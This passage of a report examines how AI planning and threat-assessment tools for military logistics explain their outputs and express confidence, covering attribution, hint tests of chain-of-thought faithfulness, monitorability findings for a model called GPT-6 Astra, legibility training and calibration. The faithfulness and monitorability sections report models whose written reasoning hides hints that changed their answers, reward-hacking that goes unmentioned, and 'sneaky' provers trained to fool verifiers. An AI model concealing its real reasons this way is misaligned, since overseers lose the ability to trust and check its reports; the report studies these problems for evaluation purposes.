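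The 3-hour figure is faithful because the planner computed it with the same costs and rules that produced the recommendation. It doesn't explain how the planner searched, and Krarup and colleagues accept that their method cannot answer questions about the planning process. But it can reveal a poor search, because on hard problems planners often return a workable plan instead of the best one, and the forced alternative is sometimes better than the original.

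The weakness is that the planner assumed a sound bridge in both runs, so the operator learns how much time avoiding the bridge adds but nothing about the risk of using it. The northern route saves 3 hours if the bridge is passable but loses 6 if it is not, and the planner's answer omits that 6-hour loss. To get it, the operator has to ask what happens if the convoy arrives and finds the bridge closed. The constraints in this method only restrict which plans the planner may choose and can't change the facts it assumes, so a display would need a separate way to edit those facts and run the planner again. That control would also expose the planner with the disconnected survey, because its route would stay the same whatever the operator entered for the bridge.

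### Explaining only the disagreement

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes telling the user only where the planner's model of the problem differs from the user's, and only as much as the user needs to make sense of the plan. A full list of the planner's assumptions would be too long to read, and the user already shares most of them.

Their example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may topple. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. That person is missing three facts about the robot: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm also lowers the body. The explanation supplies only the first fact, because that is enough to make the robot's plan the most efficient one given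 what the person now knows.

In symbols, let π be the plan and M′ the user's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete when

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′),

where C is the cost of the plan in that model and C\* is the cost of the cheapest plan available in it. A search program tries sets of corrections until it finds the smallest set that meets this condition. The shortest explanation can come undone if the user later learns another difference that makes a rival plan look better, so Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter and usually longer version that rules this out.

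If an operator thinks the bridge is too weak for loaded trucks, the explanation would say only "The bridge can bear the trucks." It would leave out the weather and the threat, since the operator's assumptions about them already match the planner's. Participants in a later user study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), understood such explanations and thought them necessary.

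The planner needs a model of what the operator believes, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume it has one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes later versions that find one explanation that suits several possible users. This would help at a change of shift, when the software cannot determine whether the new operator has read the morning's reports.

A worse problem for military use is that the method always corrects the user's model to match the planner's. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that the method assumes the planner's model is correct. Suppose engineers have just telephoned the operator to say that a flood has closed the bridge, and nobody has updated the planner. The relevant difference between the two models is the state of the bridge, so the method produces the explanation "The bridge is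 open." This explanation is short and faithfully reports what the planner assumed, but it would replace the operator's correct belief with a false one.

Chakraborti and colleagues allow that the user might negotiate a change to the planner's model instead. A display could make that easier by wording the difference neutrally: "The planner assumes the bridge is open, from a survey nine days old. You appear to assume it is closed." But if the operator has not heard about the flood either, planner and operator share the same mistake, and the method finds no difference to explain.

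### Which inputs moved the score

The threat estimate comes from a trained model, which has no list of rules to compare with anyone's beliefs. The usual approach is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) mentions two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME approximates the model's behaviour around a single case by altering the input slightly many times and fitting a simple formula to the resulting scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages over every order in which they could be added.

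Suppose the model scores a road from 0 to 1 based on disturbed earth and a parked van in the drone images.

| In the image | Threat score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Disturbed earth only | 0.3 |
| Parked van only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The disturbed earth adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes after the van, so its share is the average, 0.45. The van adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.8, which is the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

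The operator then learns that a farmer dug the ditch. The model scores the van alone at 0.2, but subtracting the disturbed earth's 0.45 from the total of 0.9 leaves 0.45, which still looks worrying. The attribution divided the credit correctly but misled the operator, because most of the score came from the van and the disturbed earth appearing together. The operator needed to run the model again without the disturbed earth.

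It is hard to test how a model would behave without a particular input. Removing a van from a photograph means putting something in its place, and if the replacement is a grey patch unlike anything in the training images, the patch itself may have caused the change in score. Inputs that usually occur together are also hard to separate. If fresh tyre tracks nearly always accompany disturbed earth, the model may depend on either, and two attribution methods can divide the credit differently.

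With images, the result is often a heat map laid over the picture. A bright patch over a van shows where the model was sensitive, but not whether it responded to the van's shape, its shadow or the verge beside it. The operator will tend to assume a sensible reason. Jansen and Pehlke similarly object that these methods describe what influenced a decision without showing the reasoning behind it, and that they often need an expert to interpret them.

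Testers can check an attribution in several ways. They can delete the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the model's score falls further than when they delete inputs at random. They can scramble the model's learned weights, and if the attribution's heat map barely changes, it was only tracing outlines in the picture. They can also train a model on images in which a mark in one corner always indicates the correct answer, then check whether the attribution highlights the mark. Passing all three tests would show that the attribution is faithful, but the model itself might still be bad. For example, an attribution might accurately show that a model treats desert sand as a sign of ambush, which would make the model unsuitable for use in a forest.

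In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Jeff Druce of the defence contractor Charles River Analytics describes RELAX, a project that uses text and graphics to explain agents that learn courses of action by trial and error. His team asked users what drove an agent's decisions and compared their answers with the drivers the team already knew. He reports statistically significant gains in understanding but gives no figures. This test requires knowing the real drivers, which researchers can know for an agent they have studied closely but an army would rarely know for a commercial model.

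### The hint test for language models

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word can depend on the words before it, so the answer can depend on the reasons written there, but it doesn't have to. A chain of thought may therefore not give the real reasons for an answer, even though it looks like an ideal explanation.

The standard check is the hint test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied it to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours that option. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced the answer. An automated grader then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

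A tester could do the same with the resupply problem by adding one sentence to the order: "The brigade commander has always preferred the northern route." If the recommendation switches from south to north but the written reasons mention only distance and weather, they omit what changed the answer.

Anthropic ran the test in 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an explanation that looked thorough did not necessarily give the real reasons. When the researchers trained models with rewards, the models exploited hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

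Those models are now old, and Young's results are higher, at 69.7% across the 12 models. The range was wide, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model did little to predict its score. The type of hint mattered as well. Young graded the same answers in two ways:

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, stricter grader | Acknowledged, looser grader |
|---|---|---|
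| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic marking system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The stricter grader, another language model, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser one accepted any telltale phrase and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the stricter grader found that only about half openly relied on the professor. Similarly, an operator who reads "the commander prefers north, but the distances also favour it" knows about the preference but can still misjudge how much it counted.

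On the stricter measure, models were least likely to disclose a hint when it was an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. These hints are also the most likely to occur in a headquarters, where an order may well contain the previous day's plan and the general's views.

The exact percentages in *Lie to Me* may be unreliable. It is a preprint by a single author, and no person checked the graders' verdicts. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make a model look less faithful than it was. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study but 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A buyer therefore needs to know the hints and the grading rule to interpret a supplier's faithfulness score.

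Buyers also need to know which text the operator will see. Many products hide the working and show only the final answer with a short justification. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, such words appeared in the working but not in the final answer. In another 11.8% they appeared in neither. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in the working in 93% of cases and in none of the 819 final answers.

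The word search is crude. It included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long text, and an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention anything. Even so, a test of the hidden reasoning provides little information about the paragraph on the operator's screen, which needs to be tested separately.

### Influences that nobody planted

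A hint test can detect only the influence that the tester thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) criticises most research on the subject for this limitation, since researchers insert one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour.

Another test needs no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, then yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. A staff could test a planning tool the same way by asking whether the north road is safer than the south road, and then whether the south road is safer than the north. Two yeses would suggest that the reasons came after the answer. In that research, models that write out long working were more faithful than others but still produced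 some unfaithful reasoning.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models for self-consistency, describes a second test, in which the tester changes the factor that the model's reasoning called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the model wrote that it chose north because of the survey, the tester replaces the survey with one that reports a collapsed span. This is the same experiment as with the search planner, and a buyer can run it without access to the model's internals.

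This test takes many runs to interpret, however. Suppose the model says it chose the northern road because the threat there is low, but still chooses that road after the tester raises the threat. The stated reason may have been false, or it may have been one of two real reasons, either of which would have been enough. A switch to the southern road would show that the model can respond to an alarming threat estimate, but not that the estimate decided its first answer.

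Researchers have also tampered with the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need those steps. Young describes work on Claude models in which the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the problem. These patterns may explain part of the variation. If the patterns hold, an operator should probably put the least weight on the written reasons for easy recommendations, which the model could have reached without them.

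Looking inside the model instead of at its text has not helped much so far. *Would this change your answer?* found that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings gave no improvement in its evaluation, including on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with reasoning switched on.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour from the text it produces. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the reasoning can leave out a good deal and still contain enough evidence to answer the reader's question.

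OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, the monitor judges whether a hint or similar change influenced the answer. In others, it identifies the steps the first model took to solve a problem, or judges whether that model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases that it clears. If the two rates are multiplied, a monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

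Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. But in two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. In those tests, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This failure matters most to an operator, because the reasons look complete.

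Astra did score higher than its predecessor when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, partly because its final answers in two tests cited the planted influence more often. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with one of its own models as the monitor, and they did not involve military plans. The company was reporting a decline in its own product, so there is little reason to suspect that it skewed the results in its favor.

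Operators or administrators of a planning tool can often choose how much reasoning the model does, and a headquarters in a hurry will choose less. It may then get a plan in seconds with hardly any reasoning to read.

Another change could remove some of the written reasoning altogether. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which part of the network passes its output back through itself several times before the model writes anything, so some of the reasoning never becomes words. Studies that Kahn mentions found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives other companies a strong reason to copy them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the experts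 Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about what other developers would do next. If they are right, tests that depend on reading the reasoning will become less useful, but testers will still be able to change the inputs and see how the recommendation responds.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also try to improve the reasoning itself. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained a large model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others, when it played a "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier trained on both kinds and became harder to fool. As training progressed, people working under time limits also judged the honest solutions more accurately.

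The prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Whether greater legibility justifies that loss of accuracy depends on who checks the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that one planner is right 90 times in 100, but its operator catches only 2 of the 10 errors, so 8 bad plans go ahead. A more legible planner is right only 86 times in 100, but the operator catches 9 of its 14 errors, so 5 bad plans go ahead. The second planner is the better choice if the operator doesn't also reject more of its good plans and has a better alternative to the plans they reject. If nobody checks the plans, or the operator is too rushed to read them, the first is better. Nobody appears to have published real figures for military planning.

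School mathematics also comes with an answer key, which the researchers needed to train the verifier, and plans have no such key. Training a prover to write checkable solutions also doesn't ensure that they are faithful, since it could find an answer one way and write it up in another. This hardly matters for claims that an operator can verify. If a clerk with a map can confirm each leg of a route and add up the hours, the route is sound however the software found it. Faithfulness matters for claims the operator can't verify, such as a statement that the model gave little weight to a report of mines because the informant was unreliable.

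*Legibility is Not Interpretability* examines the gap between reasoning that reads well and reasoning that determines the answer. It criticizes most tests for giving one verdict on a whole response, and instead compares how important each step is judged to be with how important it actually is. In the resupply case, most readers would pick "the bridge can bear the trucks" as the most important line. If deleting that line leaves the recommendation unchanged, while deleting a passing remark about the commander's wish for speed reverses it, then the explanation is clear but misleads readers about what the recommendation depends on.

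Researchers have begun training models to be faithful by rewarding them for good results on one of these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each test measures faithfulness only indirectly, and that gains on one may not carry over to others. It distinguishes tests that alter the text from tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and finds the two related but "asymmetric". A buyer should therefore test a model with a method that its developer did not train it on.

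Another option is to give the language model less of the reasoning to do. The model can translate a problem into a program that ordinary software runs, so the steps shown are the ones that produced the answer. Young notes that this fails for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program. Jansen and Pehlke propose a looser version, in which language models fill in a fixed procedure such as a table of options scored against weighted criteria, much like the Army's decision matrix. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge that the reasoning behind each score and weight remains hidden in the model. If the model counts speed double, the operator can see the 2 in the table but must take the reason for it on trust. A tester can at least add the sentence about the commander's preference for the northern route and see whether the weight on speed goes up.

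## How confidence is calculated, tested and shown to users

Operators who can't check a planner's reasons may still find its confidence figure somewhat useful if it is calibrated. But software can calculate a figure such as "90%" in several ways, some of which have little to do with how often the software is right.

### Where the figure comes from

A model that classifies images first computes a raw number for each category. A formula called softmax then turns those numbers into positive scores that add up to 1. Suppose the threat model computes 2 for "ambush" and 0 for "clear". The score for an ambush is then

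e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88.

This looks like a probability, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conversion does not ensure that it matches how often the event actually occurs. Half of the roads that score 0.88 might turn out to hide an ambush.

Engineers can correct the scores afterwards if they have cases with known answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods, of which temperature scaling is among the simplest. Engineers divide all the raw numbers by one constant before applying the formula, and they choose the constant that best fits the known results. With a constant of 2, the ambush score falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

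Language models produce a similar score for each piece of text they write. Multiplying these scores gives the probability of a whole passage, but that probability shrinks with every added word, so a long order scores lower than a short one regardless of merit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) avoids this problem by having the model list possible next steps, label them A to D, and then choose a letter, whose score doesn't depend on the length of the step's description.

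It is easier to ask the model how sure it is, and this works even when the supplier hides the scores, but the reply is itself generated text. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a model's scores can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Testing one therefore does not show whether the other is well calibrated.

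A system can also calculate confidence from how often repeated runs agree. If a planner runs 20 times and picks the northern route in 18, the display can show 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a survey that found this method better calibrated than the alternatives, though 20 runs take 20 times as much computation as one. But agreement only measures consistency, so a planner with outdated bridge data may wrongly choose the northern route all 20 times.

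Agreement among several models doesn't necessarily mean they are right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict whether attempts at software repairs would succeed. Before any work began, the three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This weakens the case for Hill and Blair's proposal to trust a plan when separate AIs agree on it.

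### Checking the figure against results

Suppose a planning system makes 100 recommendations, each with 90% confidence, and 72 prove right. Its confidence is 18 points too high. Most systems give many different confidence levels, so testers sort the outputs into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. In this example, all the outputs fall in one band, so the error is 0.18.

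The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

[72 × (0.9 − 1)² + 28 × (0.9 − 0)²] / 100 = 0.234.

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a system that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25, so this planner does only slightly better than that. If engineers assign 72% confidence to all 100 outputs, the calibration error drops to zero because 72 of them are correct, but the Brier score improves only to 0.202. The operator still can't tell which 28 are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about zero calibration error in general.

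A better planner might assign 95% confidence to 60 of its 100 recommendations, of which 57 are right, and 37.5% to the other 40, of which 15 are right. It still gets 72 right in total and its calibration error is still zero, but its Brier score falls to 0.122, and the operator knows which 40 recommendations to question.

Researchers use a separate measure, AUROC, for how well confidence figures distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the figures don't distinguish them. A buyer should ask for both calibration and AUROC, because a supplier can fix poor calibration by rescaling the figures, but rescaling doesn't improve AUROC.

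### How well calibrated language models are

Language models are, on average, moderately overconfident on ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, using a study design registered in advance. Difficulty had a strong effect. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models' confidence was 34%, but their actual chance of being right was about 10%.

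The gap is much wider on long tasks. After three models each attempted 100 software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of each model to review that model's repairs and estimate the chance that each one worked. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, from the generation before Astra, pick unsolved mathematical conjectures that it judged it could probably settle, then try to settle them.

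| Test | Model | Average confidence | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in six sets, Michael and colleagues | 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| 87 open conjectures, Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

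The mathematics result probably exaggerates overconfidence, since a model that chooses its own problems tends to pick ones whose difficulty it underestimates. Its confidence figures were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Similarly, an operator with time to check only three of ten recommendations could reasonably start with the three that have the lowest confidence figures, even if none of the ten figures is believable as a probability.

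*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested on command-line tasks was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. None of these tests involved military plans, but a plan is more like a long repair job than a quiz question, so it seems safer to expect the larger gaps.

Some models estimate their confidence well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence in every answer. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite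 at 0.367, was one of Google's newer models, so an upgrade can make confidence less reliable. GPT-5 scored worse at its low reasoning setting (0.141) than at its standard one (0.117), so a headquarters that turns the reasoning down to save time may get less reliable confidence figures.

Buyers will struggle to find calibration results in suppliers' documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent model families, and none included them. They also explain why calibration tends to get worse during development. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Training on human preferences can also damage calibration even as accuracy improves.

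Asking for faults first can reduce overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copies to look for bugs before giving a confidence figure, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's confidence dropped by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, and rescaling its original figures would have worked better. Claude's and Gemini's confidence dropped further for bad repairs, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. In one case the figure fell from 85% to 25% because the reviewer noticed that the repair left out a necessary step, and the repair did fail. The named fault may be more useful to an operator than the lower figure, because the operator can check it.

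Developers can also use a model's own results to train its confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a model for confidence that matched the outcomes of tasks in simulated, text-only worlds. The model became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not fall. It did not clearly learn to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an operator reviewing a single plan would want it to do.

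### Conformal prediction

Software can return a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, instead of attaching a confidence figure to one answer. The usual method, conformal prediction, works even when the underlying scores are badly calibrated.

Suppose a headquarters wants the set to contain the right option 90% of the time and knows the right option for 19 past supply orders.

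1. For each past order, engineers record the score that the model gave to the right option.
2. They put the 19 scores in order and take the second lowest, say 0.30, as the cut-off.
3. For a new order, the software shows every option that scores at least 0.30.

If the new order resembles the 19 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the 20 scores. Two of those 20 ranks are below the cut-off, so the set leaves out the right option at most 10% of the time. If the scores are 0.85 for north, 0.10 for south and 0.05 for waiting, the operator sees only north. If they are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the operator sees north and south and has to choose between them.

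Ren and colleagues used this to make robots ask for help. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a metal and a plastic bowl on the counter, acts alone if the set contains one action and otherwise asks a person. The method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tried. Their guarantee that the task will succeed assumes that the person picks correctly whenever the right option is in the set. This is reasonable when the person knows which bowl they meant, but it may not hold for an officer choosing between two roads, who may know no more than the planner.

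Hullman and colleagues warn against applying the 90% to an individual case, because it is an average over many cases. If four days in five are dry, a planner's sets could contain the right road on 95% of dry days and only 70% of wet ones and still meet the 90% target. An operator who relied on that figure in heavy rain would then be too confident that the set contained the right road.

### When conditions differ from the test

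Every calibration method assumes that the cases in use resemble those in the test. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which calibration got worse on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly held up. So even if the desert-trained threat model still gets most forest roads right, the judgments it makes with 90% confidence may no longer be correct 90% of the time.

Calibration can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested sets of answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time on difficult multiple-choice questions. When the settings were the same in calibration and in use, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average across eight small models. When the sets were calibrated under different settings, that share fell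 to 64% on average and 51% at worst. The only differences were how heavily the model was compressed and how sharply its scores favoured the top answer. The size of the effect varied between models and tasks, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead. An army that tests a planner in a data centre and then compresses it to fit a computer in a vehicle would be making this kind of change.

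One remedy is to calibrate under every likely setting and use the most cautious cut-off, which gives the operator longer lists. Another is to base confidence on agreement. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models in some languages and tested them in others. Its agreement-based method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own word-by-word probabilities.

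Recalibration can take little work if outcomes are known. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes research in which 50 examples with known answers restored most of the lost calibration. Analysts could label 50 drone images of forest roads in a day, but no division will carry out 50 comparable operations to recalibrate its planning system.

### From one condition to a whole plan

A plan usually depends on several things going right. Say the northern route works only if the trucks load on time (0.95), the bridge is passable (0.9) and nobody attacks the road (0.8). If these conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is

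0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684.

Each condition looks fairly safe, yet the plan fails almost one time in three. With ten conditions at 0.95 each, a plan would have a 0.60 chance of success. If a display shows the three figures in separate boxes, the operator has to multiply them, and few people will do that under pressure.

Multiplying the figures is correct only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise, each figure after the first has to be the chance of that condition given that the earlier ones hold. Suppose loading is delayed only by rain that also closes the bridge. Then loading is on time and the bridge is open 90% of the time instead of 85.5%, and the plan's figure rises to 0.72. The figure falls if the enemy watches the road more closely when the bridge is open. If the chance of no attack is 0.78 on those days, and loading is again independent, the figure is about 0.67. However the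 conditions are related, their individual probabilities mean that the chance of all three holding is between 65% and 80%.

Errors in the estimates matter more here than dependence. If one outdated intelligence report has made all three figures ten points too high, the real values are 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, and the plan's probability of success is 0.476, about 21 points lower than estimated.

Ren and colleagues handle steps that depend on one another by calibrating on complete sequences of actions. They use the lowest score along each correct sequence to set the cut-off. But this requires a set of finished tasks in which the right action is known at every step. They used 400 scenarios for calibration, a number that kitchen robots can generate.

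Such a record is hard to build for military plans. Analysts can check a vehicle detector by reviewing a thousand images and counting its mistakes, but a whole plan is carried out only once, and commanders change it as they go while the enemy reacts. Nobody learns how the rejected southern route would have turned out. Operators also approve the plans that go ahead, so the success rate of those plans is little evidence of how good the planner's weaker recommendations are. Ten results would be weak evidence anyway, since a planner whose 90% confidence was accurate would still be right seven times or fewer in about 7% of such runs.

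Simulations can supply thousands of outcomes, but they test the planner against the simulation's assumptions about the enemy. It is more practical to test the individual estimates behind a plan's confidence figure. For example, engineers can check every day whether a bridge was open when the system had given that a confidence of 0.9. A supplier who offers a single figure for a plan should be able to show how accurate the estimates behind it have been.

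### Numbers, words, ranges and warnings

A number lets the operator make calculations, such as comparing the chance that the bridge is open with the two-in-three threshold for choosing between the northern and southern routes. But "Northern route, 90%" is ambiguous. The 90% could be the chance that the bridge is open, that the convoy arrives, or that the northern route is better. These probabilities differ, and a plan with a 68% chance of success can still be the right recommendation if the other route offers 50%. Adding a decimal place, as in "68.4%", suggests a precision that the three rough estimates behind the figure don't have.

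Ranges can mislead too. In the example, the only possible arrival times are 6 hours and 15 hours, but "arrival in 6 to 15 hours" suggests that 10 hours is a reasonable guess. Showing both outcomes with their chances would be clearer. A range around a probability, such as "80% to 95%", at least shows that the estimate is rough.

Showing users a set of possible answers has some experimental support. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered trial in which online volunteers identified objects in photographs, emotions in comments and types of name in sentences. Some volunteers always saw the model's top three answers. Others saw conformal sets, which were shorter when the model was more confident and contained the right answer about as often as the top-three lists. Volunteers who saw conformal sets were more accurate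 in all three tasks, so the varying length was evidently useful to them. However, a set does not show which of its answers is more likely, and Hullman and colleagues note that users must devise their own way of choosing among them.

Warnings take the least time to read. They suit cases where the confidence score has become unreliable, for instance because the survey is more than a week old or someone has changed the model's settings since the test. Warnings depend on a cut-off that the operator may never see. The same is true of systems that turn a score into a yes or no, such as Israel's Lavender targeting system. If a warning's cut-off is too low, it appears on every screen and people learn to ignore it.

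A language model also conveys confidence through its tone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which people acted on wrong answers that sounded sure and double-checked right ones that sounded hesitant. An operator who sees an assured paragraph next to "60%" therefore gets two conflicting signals, and may well give more weight to the paragraph's tone than to the number.

### Likelihood and evidence in ICD 203

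Words such as "likely" are quick to read, but people use them to mean different things. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, assigns percentages to such words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for analysts also known as ICD 203. The directive offers two parallel sets of terms and strongly discourages mixing them.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
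|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These bands are too wide for some decisions. If a bridge is "likely" to be passable, the probability could be 60%, in which case the trucks should go south, or 75%, in which case they should go north. A planner that already has the number should print it beside the word.

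Analysts don't always follow the official lists either. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that they used a wide variety of phrases and sometimes meant something different from the official definition. Software could apply the official definitions without exception, but its readers would still interpret "probable" in their own ways.

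ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Analysts must not state both in the same sentence. (An engineer's "90% confidence" is closer to what the directive calls likelihood.) Before such rules, according to the National Intelligence University, American estimates in the early 2000s increasingly stated confidence levels without defining them, including the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Britain also uses two frameworks for different aspects of uncertainty, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). One is the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of probability terms.

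The directive covers intelligence products, not planning software, but a resupply display could borrow the distinction:

- The bridge is very likely to be passable (90%).
- Confidence in this estimate is low, because the survey is nine days old and forecasters expect heavy rain upstream.

A good forecaster would already have lowered the 90% to allow for the old survey, and the planner should do so if it can. The second line would still help by showing the operator how easily the figure could change. A 90% based on this morning's inspection is less likely to change than a 90% based on an old survey. ICD 203 similarly calls for analysts to name the indicators that would alter their judgement.

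Software can produce the second line using fixed rules based on the age of each source and how closely the current case resembles the test cases.

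## How the sources behind a recommendation are recorded and shown

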